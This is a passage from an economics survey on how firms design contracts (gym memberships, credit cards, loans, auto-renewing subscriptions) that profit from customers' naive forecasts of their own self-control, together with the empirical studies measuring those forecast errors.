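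This stops working if the later fee is high enough to make her cancel, but the nuisance of cancelling can keep her from doing so. Suppose she would pay £4 to avoid that nuisance, the service costs 40p a day, and β is 0.9. Cancelling today feels like losing £4. Cancelling tomorrow would add another 40p, but she gives tomorrow's £4.40 only nine-tenths weight, so it feels like £3.96. Like the film service's subscriber, she puts it off day after day, and after a month she has paid £12 to avoid a nuisance she values at £4. Add-on pricing, in which a buyer overlooks the cost of extras such as printer ink, also moves charges later, but there the buyer's mistake may be about the product rather than herself.

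### The bait and the price of escaping it

Eliaz and Spiegler let the seller attach any price to any action, rather than only a fixed fee and a single price per use, and they allow tastes to change for any reason. Let u(x) be the value a customer places on action x when she signs the contract, v(x) the value she places on it when she chooses, and t(x) its price. A naive customer expects to choose according to u but chooses according to v.

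For such a customer, only two outcomes in the contract matter: the bait, B, which she expects to choose, and the real outcome, R, which she will choose. The seller has to satisfy two conditions:

u(B) − t(B) ≥ 0

v(R) − t(R) ≥ v(B) − t(B)

The first is the participation constraint, which she judges by the bait. The second ensures that she switches to R when the time comes. The seller can charge up to u(B) for the bait. Putting that into the second condition gives the most it can charge for the real outcome:

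t(R) = v(R) + [u(B) − v(B)]

*The Depth and Reach of Exploitation* (Balzer and Young, 2026) derives the same price in a recent version of the model. The term in brackets measures how much appeal the bait loses between signing and choosing. When the customer chooses, she no longer thinks the bait is worth the price she agreed to, so she will pay extra to get out of it. The seller therefore picks as bait whichever outcome loses the most appeal. The cost of providing the bait doesn't matter, because nobody will take it.

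By the standard of her preferences when she signed, she loses t(R) − u(R), or

[u(B) − v(B)] − [u(R) − v(R)]

This is the depth of exploitation, and it grows as the bait and the outcome she ends up with differ more. It is zero only if that outcome has lost as much appeal as any available bait.

Eliaz and Spiegler illustrate the idea with a casino visitor who wants to play a slot machine once and would pay up to $6. After playing once, she would pay up to $5 for each of ten more games. The casino can offer a choice between games at $6 each and a free first game with the option to buy ten more for $49.99. A sophisticated visitor chooses the $6 games, because at that price she will stop after one. A naive visitor takes the free game and then buys the other ten. The casino doesn't need to make the first game free, since a price just below $6 would attract the same naive visitors.

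In a second example, customers differ in how naive they are and the seller can't tell them apart. Partial naivety here means giving some probability, θ, to the prospect that one's tastes will stay as they are, which is different from holding a single mistaken β̂. A credit card customer can spend any amount up to 1. In advance, she values the first half of that spending at its full amount and the second half at 50 per cent. When the time comes, she values all of it at its full amount. If lending costs the company 0.6 per unit and θ is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the company offers two cards:

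- The plain card charges 0.5 for spending 0.5, and a prohibitive rate on anything more.
- The teaser card charges 0.4 for spending 0.5, and 0.9 for spending 1.

Customers who think their tastes are at least 60 per cent likely to stay the same choose the teaser card, because it charges less for spending 0.5. They all end up spending 1. They pay 0.9 for what they valued at 0.75 in advance, and the company earns 0.3 from each of them, compared with 0.2 from a customer with the plain card. The company doesn't have to identify the naive customers, because people who foresee the temptation avoid the teaser card.

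The 0.15 is a loss only from the point of view of the self who signed the contract. The later self, who does the spending, values it at 1 and pays 0.9, so she gains 0.1, while the later self of a plain-card customer breaks even. Eliaz and Spiegler call the teaser contract exploitative because they judge it from the signing self's point of view.

The amount the company can take from the customer is also limited. They disagree about what she will want, and if a court could observe her tastes, both would happily bet unlimited sums on the answer. But a contract can refer only to what she does, so if the company charges too much for the real outcome, she will choose the bait instead.

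### A job with a generous wage that nobody earns

Laibson (2018), in *Private Paternalism, the Commitment Puzzle, and Model-Free Equilibrium*, builds a contract of this kind for a worker. Effort e gives her a disutility of ½e² on the day she works and produces e for the firm, and the wage comes later. Her β is 0.5, her maximum effort is 1, and she would get 0.5 if she turned the job down.

The firm offers the worker a wage of 1 for an effort of 1. In advance, she values this at the wage minus the cost of effort, 1 − ½ = 0.5. Turning the job down is worth the same to her, and she accepts. The contract also lets her make an effort of 0.5 for a wage of 0.25, an option she doesn't expect to use. On the day, she gives the wage half its weight, so full effort is worth 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 and half effort is worth 0.125 − 0.125 = 0. Laibson assumes that she chooses half effort when the two are equal, and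 a slightly higher wage for half effort would make her prefer it. She ends up with 0.25 − 0.125 = 0.125, which is 0.375 less than if she had turned the job down. The firm gets output of 0.5, pays her 0.25 and keeps 0.25.

An honest contract would have earned the firm nothing, because the most that worker and firm can produce together, after counting her effort, is 1 − ½ = 0.5, and she can get that much elsewhere. Her mistake is the only reason for the two to deal with each other. The gym's contract moved 0.045 from the member to the gym without waste. Here the worker loses 0.375 and the firm gains 0.25, so 0.125 is wasted.

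Laibson's general formulas show what the bait is worth to the firm. If z is the value of turning the job down and ē the greatest possible effort, then

advertised wage = z + ½ē²

wage she receives = z + ½β − ½(1/β − 1)ē²

Raising ē makes the advertised job harder and better paid, but lowers the wage she actually gets. With ē = 1.2 instead of 1, the advertised wage rises from 1 to 1.22 and the actual wage falls from 0.25 to 0.03. If she did the advertised work, the firm would pay 1.22 for output of 1.2 and make a small loss, but it can afford to make the offer because it knows she won't do that work.

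The job example is useful mainly because it isolates the mechanism. Laibson does not think many jobs work this way. Workers often complain of overwork but seldom complain that an employer tricked them into doing too little, and many firms use deadlines and progress reports to get more effort out of people. He finds exploitative contracts more convincing in product markets, such as credit cards and health clubs.

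### Tastes the buyer did not foresee

In the cases so far, a customer's tastes would have changed whatever she bought, but with a habit, the first purchase creates the taste for the second. *Optimal pricing scheme for addictive goods* (Triviza, 2024) studies a buyer who has two chances to buy, under a contract that sets a joining fee and a separate price for each unit before she tries either. Having the first unit makes a second more attractive and makes going without a second unpleasant.

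If the buyer foresees all this, a monopolist sells both units at cost and sets the fee equal to her whole expected gain. If she foresees too little of it, the monopolist prices the first unit below cost and the second above cost. Triviza compares this scheme with mobile phone contracts that include a cheap allowance and charge heavily for going over it.

The seller sets a high second price because the buyer underestimates how likely she is to want a second unit. Raising that price takes little off the fee she will accept and brings in more than she expects. But she does foresee that buying the first unit means paying more for the next, which gives her a reason to hold back, so the seller cuts the first price to overcome it. The cut costs the seller little, since the buyer predicts her use of the first unit correctly and pays for its value in the fee.

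Whether the scheme harms her depends on how the first unit changes her preferences. Suppose the second unit costs £6. Before trying the product, she thinks that unit would be worth £5 to her, so she doesn't expect to buy it. In one case, the first unit raises the value of the second to £8, and going without would feel like losing £1. She buys the second unit and is £2 better off than she expected. In another case, the second unit is still worth £5, but going without would feel like losing £4. She buys it to avoid that feeling and is £1 worse off than she expected. In both cases, the seller makes a £6 sale that she didn't expect.

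Triviza calls buyers "mostly habit-forming" if they underestimate what the contract is worth to them and "mostly addicted" if they overestimate it. Prices follow the same pattern for both groups, but only the mostly addicted buyers lose by their mistake. Naive buyers in the mostly habit-forming group get more than they paid for, and some refuse contracts they would have been glad to have. Forcing the seller to charge the same price for every unit can raise welfare when buyers are mostly addicted and badly underestimate how much they will buy.

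This verdict depends on counting the acquired taste at full value. In the first case, the buyer originally thought the second unit was worth £5, and by that standard £6 might be a bad price, whatever she came to feel later. Triviza's measure uses the buyer's later preferences, whereas Eliaz and Spiegler's uses her earlier ones.

### Why a small mistake can be expensive

In the gym contract, a member who is nearly right about herself loses very little. If her β is 0.5 and she believes it is 0.51, she pays a fee of about 0.137 instead of 0.135. Heidhues and Kőszegi (2010), in *Exploiting Naïvete about Self-Control in the Credit Market*, show that a borrower who is nearly right can still lose a lot if the loan has large penalties.

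The borrower takes a loan and repays it in two instalments, q and then r, with no interest. The burden of an instalment rises faster than its size, because finding the second £100 in a month is harder than finding the first. Suppose the burdens are ½q² and ½r². In advance, she values the contract at the size of the loan minus both burdens. When the first instalment falls due, she gives the burden of the second only half as much weight as before (β = 0.5).

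A sophisticated borrower gets a loan of 2 and a binding schedule of two instalments of 1. This is worth 2 − ½ − ½ = 1 to her, the most that any break-even loan can give. A naive borrower gets a loan of 3 with two ways to repay:

- She can repay 1.73 at the first date and nothing afterwards, at a cost of 1.5.
- She can repay 1 at the first date and 2 at the second, at a cost of ½ + 2 = 2.5.

She expects to repay quickly and gain 3 − 1.5 = 1.5. But when the first instalment falls due, the slow schedule seems to cost 0.5 + 1 = 1.5, the same as the quick one, and she takes it. Her true gain is 3 − 2.5 = 0.5, half of what the sophisticated borrower gets. She also borrowed 50% more than that borrower because she thought the loan was cheap. If she had repaid quickly, the lender would have lost 1.27.

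Now suppose she believes her β is 0.51. She predicts that the slow schedule will feel like 1.52, slightly worse than 1.5, so she still expects to repay quickly. She has misjudged her later feelings by 0.02 and the cost of her loan by 1. The loss is the same for every β̂ above 0.5, because it depends only on which schedule she expects to choose.

The gym member was free to go slightly less often than she planned, so a slightly wrong belief produced a slightly wrong forecast. The borrower can't make a similarly small change to her plan. Heidhues and Kőszegi therefore consider a rule requiring contracts to let people defer any amount at a single rate of interest. Suppose the borrower owes 1.5 at the first date and must pay 2 later for every 1 she defers. With a β of 0.5, she repays 1 at each date. If she believes her β is 0.51, she expects to repay about 1.01 at the first date and 0.99 at the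 second, so her forecast is almost right.

They see the same pattern in American credit cards that charged no interest if the customer paid the full balance within the month, but charged interest on every purchase if she left any of it unpaid. The Credit CARD Act of 2009 restricted some such charges. Opponents argued that such rules would reduce lending. The model also predicts less lending, but borrowers in the model are better off because they had been borrowing too much.

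The sharp jump doesn't depend on borrowers being certain of a wrong value of β. Heidhues and Kőszegi find that a borrower whose beliefs cluster tightly around her true β still does much worse than a sophisticated one, provided she sees a material chance that she has more self-control than she really does. Underestimating her self-control doesn't make her worse off. The model assumes that she can't default and deals with only one lender. If she could refinance freely at the first date, she would never repay more than she expected, although Heidhues and Kőszegi suspect that over a longer period she might put off looking for a better loan. Small mistakes therefore lead to large losses only when a contract has a steep penalty and is hard to leave, and such losses are less likely where people can adjust a little at a time.

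### What a seller gains by knowing who is naive

Suppose half of a gym's potential customers are fully naive and the gym can offer only one fee. At a fee of 0.135, everyone joins and the gym earns 0.045 from each. At 0.18, only the naive half join, and the gym earns 0.09 from each of them, or 0.045 per potential customer. Offering both fees would not help, because visits are free either way and naive customers would choose the lower fee. If the gym could tell who was naive, it could charge each group its own fee and earn an average of 0.0675 per potential customer, 50% more than with a single fee.

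A seller with a freer choice of contracts may not need to know which customers are naive. In Balzer and Young's version of the model, in which customers are either fully naive or sophisticated, the seller earns as much from a well-designed menu of contracts as it would if it could tell the two types apart. Data about naivety are therefore most valuable to firms that cannot sort their customers by offering them a choice of contracts.

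In *Naïveté-Based Discrimination*, Heidhues and Kőszegi (2017) study how everyone else is affected when firms get data that identify naive customers. They find that a firm that knows a customer is naive becomes more willing to create waste to exploit her. In their main example, lenders offer more credit than is socially optimal so that naive borrowers will pay more unexpected interest.

Letting a lender identify naive borrowers can make things worse overall. Suppose that extra lending of x to one borrower wastes ½x², which the lender has to absorb, and brings in unexpected interest of x if the borrower is naive. If half the borrowers are naive and the lender can't tell which, it expects a profit of ½x − ½x² from each and chooses x = ½. Average waste and average profit are then both 0.125. If it can tell, it lends nothing extra to sophisticated borrowers and chooses x = 1 for naive ones, which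 doubles both averages to 0.25. The sophisticated half no longer get unwanted credit, but waste rises faster than lending, so the extra harm done to the naive half outweighs this benefit.

The effect of information about customers' naivety on total welfare depends on which trades exploitation distorts. According to *Naïveté-Based Discrimination*, if exploiting naive customers distorts only trades with sophisticated ones, a firm that can identify naive customers perfectly maximizes total welfare, though imperfect information often lowers it. If exploitation distorts only trades with naive customers, the information makes no difference to total welfare. An earlier seminar abstract, Kőszegi and Heidhues's *Naivete-Based Discrimination*, made a broader claim about credit, that better information about borrowers' β or β̂ always lowers welfare.

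These calculations assume a fixed number of naive customers. Balzer and Young instead let each customer become sophisticated at a cost, in time or advice, and assume that she does so if this cost is less than her loss from staying naive. A seller who takes more from each naive customer therefore has fewer of them. Suppose the customers in the credit card example are either fully naive or sophisticated. With fixed beliefs, the company would want each naive customer to lose 0.25, and its extra profit from each would be 0.8 times her loss. If customers can learn, and the cost of learning is spread evenly between 0 and 0.25, a loss of x leaves a share 1 − 4x of customers naive, so the company maximises (1 − 4x) × 0.8x. It chooses x = 0.125, so half the customers learn and the rest lose half as much as before. Balzer and Young prove that a monopolist in this position never exploits naive customers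 more deeply than it would with fixed beliefs, but still exploits them to some extent if doing so was profitable with fixed beliefs.

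## How wrong people's forecasts are and what firms earn from them

The contracts in the previous section earn extra money only if customers mispredict their own behaviour and are still mispredicting it when they sign. To check whether they do, researchers need to know both what people expected to do and what they did. Company records usually contain only what people did, and as the £120 example showed, that may not be enough to tell whether they foresaw it. Researchers therefore ask people to forecast their behaviour and later compare the forecasts with what they did.

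### Asking people what they will do

In *Naiveté, Projection Bias, and Habit Formation in Gym Attendance*, Acland and Levy (2014) asked students and staff at the University of California, Berkeley, how often they would visit the campus gym in particular weeks later in the term. They recruited 120 people who did not exercise regularly and analysed data from 111 of them. Each person made these predictions twice, a month apart, and card swipes at the gym recorded their visits.

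People asked to predict their gym visits may give a flattering number, since they lose no money if they are wrong. Paying them for accuracy can change how often they go, because they can earn the money by making their prediction come true. Acland and Levy asked for plain predictions, but they also showed participants coupons that paid between $1 and $7 for each day at the gym in a given week, and had them choose between a coupon and various fixed sums. Someone who values a $1 coupon at $3 presumably expects to go about three times. At the first meeting, participants valued a $1 coupon at about $3.40 on average. When asked directly, they predicted about 3.3 visits in a week when they held one.

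The first method's predictions were 2.5 to 5.5 times the actual number of visits, and the second method's were 2 to 4 times the actual number.

How people valued the coupons also hints at whether they wanted help with self-control. Suppose someone expects to go twice in a week without a coupon and three times with one that pays $2 per visit, for a total of $6. If she has no self-control problem, she would rather not make the third visit unless paid, so the coupon is worth a little less than $6 to her. If she knows she tends to skip visits she wants to make, she may value the coupon at more than $6 because it also gets her to make the third visit. Participants generally valued the coupons at less than the payout implied by their own predictions, and a measure of their risk aversion did not explain the gap. This suggests that they expected few self-control problems.

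Some of the error may have had nothing to do with self-control. The second set of predictions was about 0.7 visits a week lower than the first, even when Acland and Levy compared only predictions made five weeks ahead. Participants may have overestimated their free time at the start of term, or expected their initial enthusiasm to last. Even the later predictions, though, were at least double the actual number of visits.

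Acland and Levy's second finding, about gym habits, has held up less well. A week before the first round of predictions, they offered about half the participants $100 if they went to the gym eight times during the month between the two rounds. After that month, this group went about 0.19 more times a week than the others until the winter break. They had not predicted the increase, although they already knew about the offer when they made their first predictions. Acland and Levy interpreted this as a habit that people failed to foresee because of projection bias. *Comment on "Naiveté, Projection Bias, and Habit Formation in Gym Attendance"* reports that the original paper misstated its statistical estimates and that the correct ones do not confirm any habit. If so, the participants were right not to expect one. The criticism does not affect the finding that both groups overpredicted their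 attendance.

Most of the Berkeley volunteers had no gym membership when the study began, so they are imperfect stand-ins for paying customers. *Can Financial Incentives Help People Trying to Establish New Habits?* describes an experiment with 836 people who had just joined a private gym. They too substantially overestimated how often they would go, and payments for going in the first six weeks did not affect their visits after that.

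Laboratory experiments remove some of the remaining doubts, because the researcher sets both the work and the wage. In *An Experiment on Time Preference and Misprediction in Unpleasant Tasks*, Augenblick and Rabin (2019) had 100 participants choose, over seven weeks and at various wages, how many dull transcription tasks to do immediately or on a later date. Participants chose 10 to 12 per cent fewer tasks for the present than for any future date, as the β model predicts, and their estimated β was 0.83.

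Participants also predicted the choices they would make when the work was immediate. Augenblick and Rabin's individual estimates imply that people understood only 9 to 18 per cent of their own present bias, so someone with a β of 0.83 would believe it was roughly 0.97 to 0.985 (β̂). In an earlier version of their gym study, Acland and Levy estimated that participants foresaw about a third of their present bias, so someone with a β of 0.7 would expect 0.9. Estimating this from gym visits takes strong assumptions, so the laboratory figure is probably more reliable.

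### Seeing it in everyone else

People may fail to predict their own present bias because they have never noticed that present bias exists. *Asymmetric Naïveté* (Fedyk 2016) tested this by asking participants about other people as well as themselves. Participants watched characters appear on a screen and pressed a key at every asterisk, in one-minute rounds. Once a week for four weeks, they chose how many extra rounds to do for 10 to 30 cents each, sometimes for that day and sometimes for a later one. The computer then picked one of the choices they had made for that day, whether made that day or earlier, and they had to carry it out.

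The 198 people who finished the experiment chose an average of 30 rounds of work when they decided in advance and 26.5 when the work was about to start. Those who predicted their own later choices foresaw almost none of this drop. Those who predicted other people's choices expected a drop of only about 1.4 rounds.

The published version of *Asymmetric Naïveté* uses such answers to estimate parameters. The true β was 0.82, but participants believed that other people's β was 0.87 and their own was 1.03. By these estimates, they foresaw about 72 per cent of other people's bias (0.13 of the 0.18 by which β fell short of 1) and none of their own, which amounts to full naivety about themselves.

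In the 2016 draft, 166 of the 364 people who agreed to take part dropped out, 86 of them before completing the first session. Those who stayed for all four weeks of the asterisk task may not be typical, but Fedyk found the same pattern in a setting that was harder to leave, an accounting course at the University of San Francisco. On the first day, 57 students learned that they had to choose a company to study and email their choice to the instructor by 2 April. On average, they expected to send it 22 days before the deadline and expected their classmates to send it 9 days before. The class actually sent it 7 days before.

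Unexpected work can't easily explain that result. If the students had forgotten how busy the spring would be, they should have been too optimistic about their classmates as well. Still, people may expect to be free themselves and expect others to be busy. In the published experiment, people who thought they were less present-biased than others also tended to overestimate how much free time they would have and how much they would enjoy the task. It is therefore hard to say how much of the measured naivety concerns preferences and how much concerns time, though a gym can profit from either.

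### Whether experience corrects the forecast

A member who misjudges how often she will visit can later compare her forecast with her actual visits. *Learning about One's Self*, by Le Yaouanq and Schwardmann, tests whether people draw the right conclusion from such evidence. Participants decided how much of a laborious task to do on each of two dates. In the week before each date, they predicted their own effort and said whether they would like to commit to an amount. They were present-biased and at first naive about it, but after the first date they revised their predictions about as much as Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, requires. Enough rounds of such learning would eliminate the naivety. However, participants underestimated how much they would learn, which could leave people with too little reason to test themselves.

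In that experiment the evidence was recent and hard to overlook. People's memories of how often they went to the gym are less reliable. *Biased Memory and Perceptions of Self-Control*, by Sial, Sydnor and Taubinsky, uses data from a field experiment on exercise and finds that people overestimate their past visits. Those who overestimated more also overpredicted their future visits more, and would pay less for an incentive to go. Sial and his co-authors estimate that people with worse memories are more naive about their present bias but no more present-biased. Someone who planned eight visits, made three and remembers six can correctly revise their forecast based on what they remember and still expect twice as many visits as they will make. The two errors may also share a cause, if people overestimate both their past and future visits because they like to think of themselves as athletic.

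Past borrowing is harder to misremember. *Are High-Interest Loans Predatory?* (Allcott, Kim, Taubinsky and Zinman, 2022) studied customers of a payday lender, which makes small, expensive loans due on the borrower's next payday. The quarter of customers with the least experience of these loans underestimated how likely they were to borrow again, while the other three quarters were right on average. Customers may have learned from experience, but the most experienced are also those who borrow all the time, and they need little insight to predict another loan. Individual customers may also have made errors that cancel out in the average.

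Ali (2011), in *Learning Self-Control*, worked out when learning from one's own behaviour must lead to sophistication (an accurate view of one's own self-control) and when it may not. In his model, a far-sighted planner decides each day whether to leave a choice open, and a short-sighted doer makes the choice if it is open. The planner doesn't know how much self-control the doer has and can learn this only by watching what the doer chooses.

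Suppose exercise brings a later benefit of 0.75 and takes effort that is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The doer counts only a fraction θ of the benefit, and so exercises when the effort is below 0.75θ. If the planner binds the doer to exercise every day, the average gain is 0.75 − 0.5 = 0.25. If the planner leaves the choice open, the average gain is 0.18 when θ is 0.4 and about 0.28 when θ is 0.9. A planner who knew θ would therefore bind the doer when θ is 0.4 but not when it is 0.9.

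Someone whose θ is 0.4 may believe it is probably 0.9. They leave the choice open and expect to exercise on about two days in three, but manage only three days in ten. They eventually see enough evidence to change their mind. Someone whose θ is 0.9 may instead have a run of difficult days, decide that θ is probably 0.4, and bind themselves. They then exercise every day regardless of their self-control, so they learn nothing more about it and may stay bound for good. In Ali's model, overconfidence therefore eventually disappears, but underconfidence can last forever.

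Ali calls his condition for avoiding this trap "full commitment distinguishability". It requires that people who would bind themselves completely if they knew their own θ can do so through an arrangement that would still leave some choice to anyone who ought not to be completely bound. Anyone who uses such an arrangement keeps getting evidence, because a different sort of doer would sometimes behave differently under it. The condition also holds if nobody who knew their own θ would want to bind themselves completely.

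A refundable deposit can achieve this in the exercise example. The planner pays 0.3375 in advance and gets 0.45 back on any day the doer exercises. With θ = 0.4, the doer now exercises whenever the effort is below 0.3 + 0.45 = 0.75, which is exactly when exercise is worthwhile. This happens on three days in four, so the refunds cover the deposit on average. A doer with θ = 0.9 would exercise every day under the same terms, and the planner would notice the difference. Ali shows that savings accounts that lock up a minimum sum also meet the condition, since a person with more self-control will sometimes save more than the minimum.

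Even so, gyms may not run out of naive customers. Ali's model assumes that the planner gives the truth some chance from the start and sees the doer's choices correctly. Someone who is certain of a β̂ of 1 would never revise it, and someone who remembers more gym visits than they made would draw the wrong lesson from them. Ali also finds that learning can be slow when people have to discover how much they like an activity and how readily they give in at the same time, as most new gym members do. A seller can profit from the error as long as it lasts until the customer signs.

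### What gym members paid

*Paying Not to Go to the Gym* (DellaVigna and Malmendier, 2006) uses the billing and attendance records of 7,752 members of three New England health clubs, from 1997 to early 2001, to study how much businesses earn from such errors. At two of the clubs, members could choose a monthly contract at $70 to $85 that renewed automatically until they cancelled, an annual contract for the price of ten months that expired unless they renewed it, or a $100 pass for ten visits.

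The main results cover 866 people who began on the monthly contract without a large subsidy. In their first six months, they paid about $75 a month and made 4.4 visits a month, or $17.27 a visit. Four in five would have paid less for the same visits with passes. Members who joined in the first six months of the sample spent an average of $1,423 over their whole membership, $614 more than the same visits would have cost with passes.

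The large overpayment was among people who paid roughly the full price themselves. They were a minority of the clubs' members, many of whom had employers who paid part of the fee. Across all 6,875 people who started on a monthly contract, members paid $10.35 a visit, close to the price of a pass.

An unlimited membership also gives people the option to go more often, and someone who can't tell how busy she will be might sensibly pay for that. This can explain why some members overpaid, but not why members overpaid on average. If their forecasts were right on average, heavy use by some would offset light use by others, and the average price of a visit would be below $10. A dislike of paying per visit is also an unconvincing explanation, because avoiding those payments would have to be worth over $7 a visit to members, and the pass required only a short form. DellaVigna and Malmendier also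 consider members who like a flat fee because a charge for each visit would discourage them from going on the day. These are the sophisticated customers of the gym pricing model, and we can't tell them from naive ones by the overpayment alone.

In a Californian shopping mall, DellaVigna and Malmendier asked 48 people who used a health club how often they expected to go in the following month. The average answer was 9.5 visits, while health-club records showed an average of 4.2. When told to imagine going five times a month, 30 of the 48 preferred a ten-visit pass to a monthly contract. The monthly contract therefore suits people who expect to go as often as the respondents did, but not most people who forecast accurately. The comparison is weakened because the forecasts and the visits came from different people on opposite coasts. Acland and Levy's study compared forecasts and visits for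 the same people, which makes it safer to infer that people overestimate how often they will go.

The clubs also earned money from members who had stopped coming. Those on monthly contracts let an average of 2.31 full months pass between their last visit and the end of the contract, at a cost of $187, and a fifth of them took at least four months. DellaVigna and Malmendier calculate that if an hour on a quiet day is worth $10 and cancelling saves $2.33 a day, it is reasonable to wait at most four or five days on average for a convenient day to cancel. A sophisticated person with a β of 0.8 would take at most a day longer.

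A naive person can take much longer to cancel, because each day they expect to do it soon. In DellaVigna and Malmendier's simulation with a β of 0.7, the average delay was over 60 days and about a fifth of people took more than 120, much as in the clubs' records. The simulation matches the records only if cancelling is about equally tiresome every day. If the effort varies a lot, an easy day soon comes along, and even simulated naive people cancel earlier than the records show.

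Forgetting could also produce long delays in cancelling, but forgetful people who knew their own weakness would have been wary of the monthly contract, which renews automatically. About nine in ten members chose it. They paid a fifth more per month than annual members for the right to leave at any time. Annual members went to the gym more often in their first months, so they should have been more likely to stay. Yet after 14 months, DellaVigna and Malmendier found that monthly members were 17 per cent more likely to still be enrolled, allowing for age and other differences.

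The table lists which explanations can account for which findings.

| Explanation | Overpaying at the start | Expecting too many visits | Cancelling late | Monthly members staying longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dislike of paying per visit | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Forgetting to cancel | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Present bias, foreseen | Yes | No | No | No |
| Present bias, not foreseen | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
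| Overrating one's future efficiency | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sales pressure | Yes | No | Yes | Doubtful |

Sales staff had a motive to push the monthly contract, since most customers paid more under it. They might not have mentioned the pass, but 1,566 members belonged to a health insurance plan whose own material listed a discounted membership beside a price of $6 a visit. Those who took the membership on a monthly contract still paid $10.31 a visit. Not knowing about the per-visit price can't explain their choice, but DellaVigna and Malmendier accept that persuasion by sales staff may account for part of what they found.

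The evidence cannot distinguish naivety about present bias from a general belief among members that they will be more efficient next month. Members who overpaid most per visit also tended to take longest to cancel, which suggests a common cause, but the correlation was only about 0.19. Together, the records and the survey are good evidence that people mispredicted their own behaviour, but weaker evidence that a change in preferences was the reason. The $614 is an average over everyone on the monthly contract, so it understates the loss of the most naive members and includes some money that others may have paid willingly for a push to exercise.

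### Teaser rates

People can also choose badly among credit card offers because they misjudge themselves. Haiyan Shui and Lawrence Ausubel's 2004 study, *Time Inconsistency in the Credit Card Market*, used an experiment in which an American card issuer mailed out different introductory offers at random. More people accepted a low rate that lasted a short time than a somewhat higher rate that lasted longer. Many who took the lower rate kept borrowing after it ended, so the longer offer would have cost them less.

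Suppose one credit card charges 5 per cent a year for six months and 16 per cent after that, while another charges 8 per cent for a full year. On a balance of $2,000 repaid after six months, the first card costs $50 in interest and the second $80. If the customer keeps the balance for the whole year, the first costs $210 and the second $160. A person who expects to repay the debt within six months should take the first card, but if they take the whole year, they pay the bank $50 more than they would have on the second.

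The issuer assigned the offers at random, so differences between recipients cannot explain the result, but other causes can. Some customers may have looked at the headline rate and ignored how long it lasted, which is a mistake about the product. Others may have lost income or faced a bill that nobody could have foreseen, although such bad luck should not recur across a large group unless people are generally too optimistic about their finances. Some may also have been slow to move their debt to another card after the low rate expired. Choosing the short offer suggests that customers wrongly forecast their borrowing, whereas staying afterwards shows only inertia. DellaVigna and Malmendier cite this study among three that estimate β from behaviour outside the laboratory. The estimates are between 0.5 and 0.8, which implies a stronger bias than the 0.82 and 0.83 from the laboratory tasks.

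### Subscriptions that renew themselves

Data sets on subscriptions are much larger but contain less information about beliefs. In *Selling Subscriptions*, Einav, Klopack and Mahoney (2025) used a payment card network's records to study ten large American services, including entertainment, home security and newspapers. When a card expires or goes missing, its owner usually has to give each service the new details. For a month or so, doing nothing ends the subscription instead of continuing it.

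The final sample contains about 635,000 subscriptions whose owners received a new card 6, 12 or 18 months after signing up. About 2 per cent of the original subscribers left in an ordinary month, compared with about 8 per cent in each of the two months around the replacement. Spending on groceries and petrol soon returned to its earlier level, so people had not stopped using the account. This is evidence against the possibility that they had merely moved the subscription to another card while they waited for the new one.

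Einav and his co-authors fitted two models to these figures. In one, subscribers consider whether to continue only now and then. They do so in an estimated 18 per cent of months on average, or about once every five or six months. Over ten simulated years, this makes the seller's revenue 87 per cent higher on average than if subscribers reconsidered every month. The effect varies widely between services. Full attention would cut the average subscription from 23.8 months to 20.4 at one service and from 14.2 months to 3.9 at another.

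In the other model, subscribers think about their subscription every month but find it a nuisance to change anything, and the average gain in revenue is 120 per cent. That figure compares automatic renewal with automatic cancellation, so it includes revenue not only from unwanted subscriptions but also from some people who like the service but would let it lapse rather than type in a card number. Both simulations also treat everyone who leaves as gone for good, although about a fifth of those who stopped for two months or more came back during the study.

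Both models fit well, and the data can't determine which is right. Einav and colleagues lean towards inattention, partly because nearly nine in ten people in a consumer survey underestimated their spending on subscriptions. Naive procrastination may also explain some of the results. Someone who keeps planning to cancel next month looks in the data like someone who intensely dislikes cancelling, and for three of the ten services the estimated nuisance of cancelling was at least three times the average benefit to a new subscriber.

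These results show inertia, but not that anyone made a wrong forecast. Einav and colleagues take the people who signed up as given. A subscriber who knew she would be slow to cancel might have signed up anyway and accepted paying for a few wasted months. The seller would still collect the extra revenue, but it would not be exploiting her in the sense used here, because correcting her forecast would change nothing.

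Evidence on whether people expect to be slow to cancel has to come from their decisions at sign-up. Einav and colleagues describe an experiment by Miller, Sahni and Strulov-Shlain at a European newspaper, which offered some readers a subscription that would renew automatically and others one that would end unless they renewed it. Fewer people took the offer with automatic renewal. At least some readers expected to be slow to cancel and therefore declined, so a seller that earns more from existing subscribers through automatic renewal also loses some potential customers.

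## Whether competition, reputation or education protects naive customers

Some of the newspaper readers who turned down automatic renewal might have subscribed to a rival that made leaving easy. If enough customers are like them, firms that exploit customers' wrong forecasts should lose business to firms that don't. Customers might also learn to forecast better, or rely instead on how a service worked out for other people. Economists have modelled all three, and in their models competition protects customers less than one might expect.

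### An honest hotel with no guests

Gabaix and Laibson's *Shrouded Attributes, Consumer Myopia, and Information Suppression in Competitive Markets* (2006) shows how an honest firm can fail even when telling customers the truth costs it nothing. Suppose a hotel room costs £80 a night to supply. The hotel also charges guests £20 for parking, which costs nothing to provide, but nobody thinks about parking when they book. Competition pushes the room price down to £60, since a hotel that charged more would lose its bookings to one that charged £60 and collected the other £20 for parking.

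A rival then opens with free parking and a room price of £80, and advertises what the other hotels charge for parking. Every guest sees and believes the advert. But a guest who knows about the charge can book a £60 room at one of the other hotels and park a few streets away, which she dislikes as much as paying £5. That comes to £65, so she has no reason to pay the rival £80. The rival attracts no guests, and the other hotels lose £20 on each guest who reads the advert.

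A customer who learns to avoid a hidden charge becomes less profitable to every firm, including the one that taught her. Gabaix and Laibson call this the curse of debiasing. It depends on some customers not thinking about the charge at all. Rational customers would assume that a price a hotel hides is high, and hotels would then gain by publishing it.

Once some guests know about the charge, hotels can't afford to sell rooms at £60. If half of them know, the price is £70. An unaware guest pays £90 with parking, and an informed guest pays £70 and spends effort worth £5 to avoid the charge. The hotel makes £10 on each unaware guest and loses £10 on each informed guest, but it can't turn informed guests away because it can't identify them when they book. Compared with an honest price of £80, the unaware guest loses £10, the informed guest gains £5, and the other £5 is the effort of walking back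 from the car. The gain from the unaware guests' error goes to the informed guests and the hotel only breaks even, so the exploitation can't be seen in its profits.

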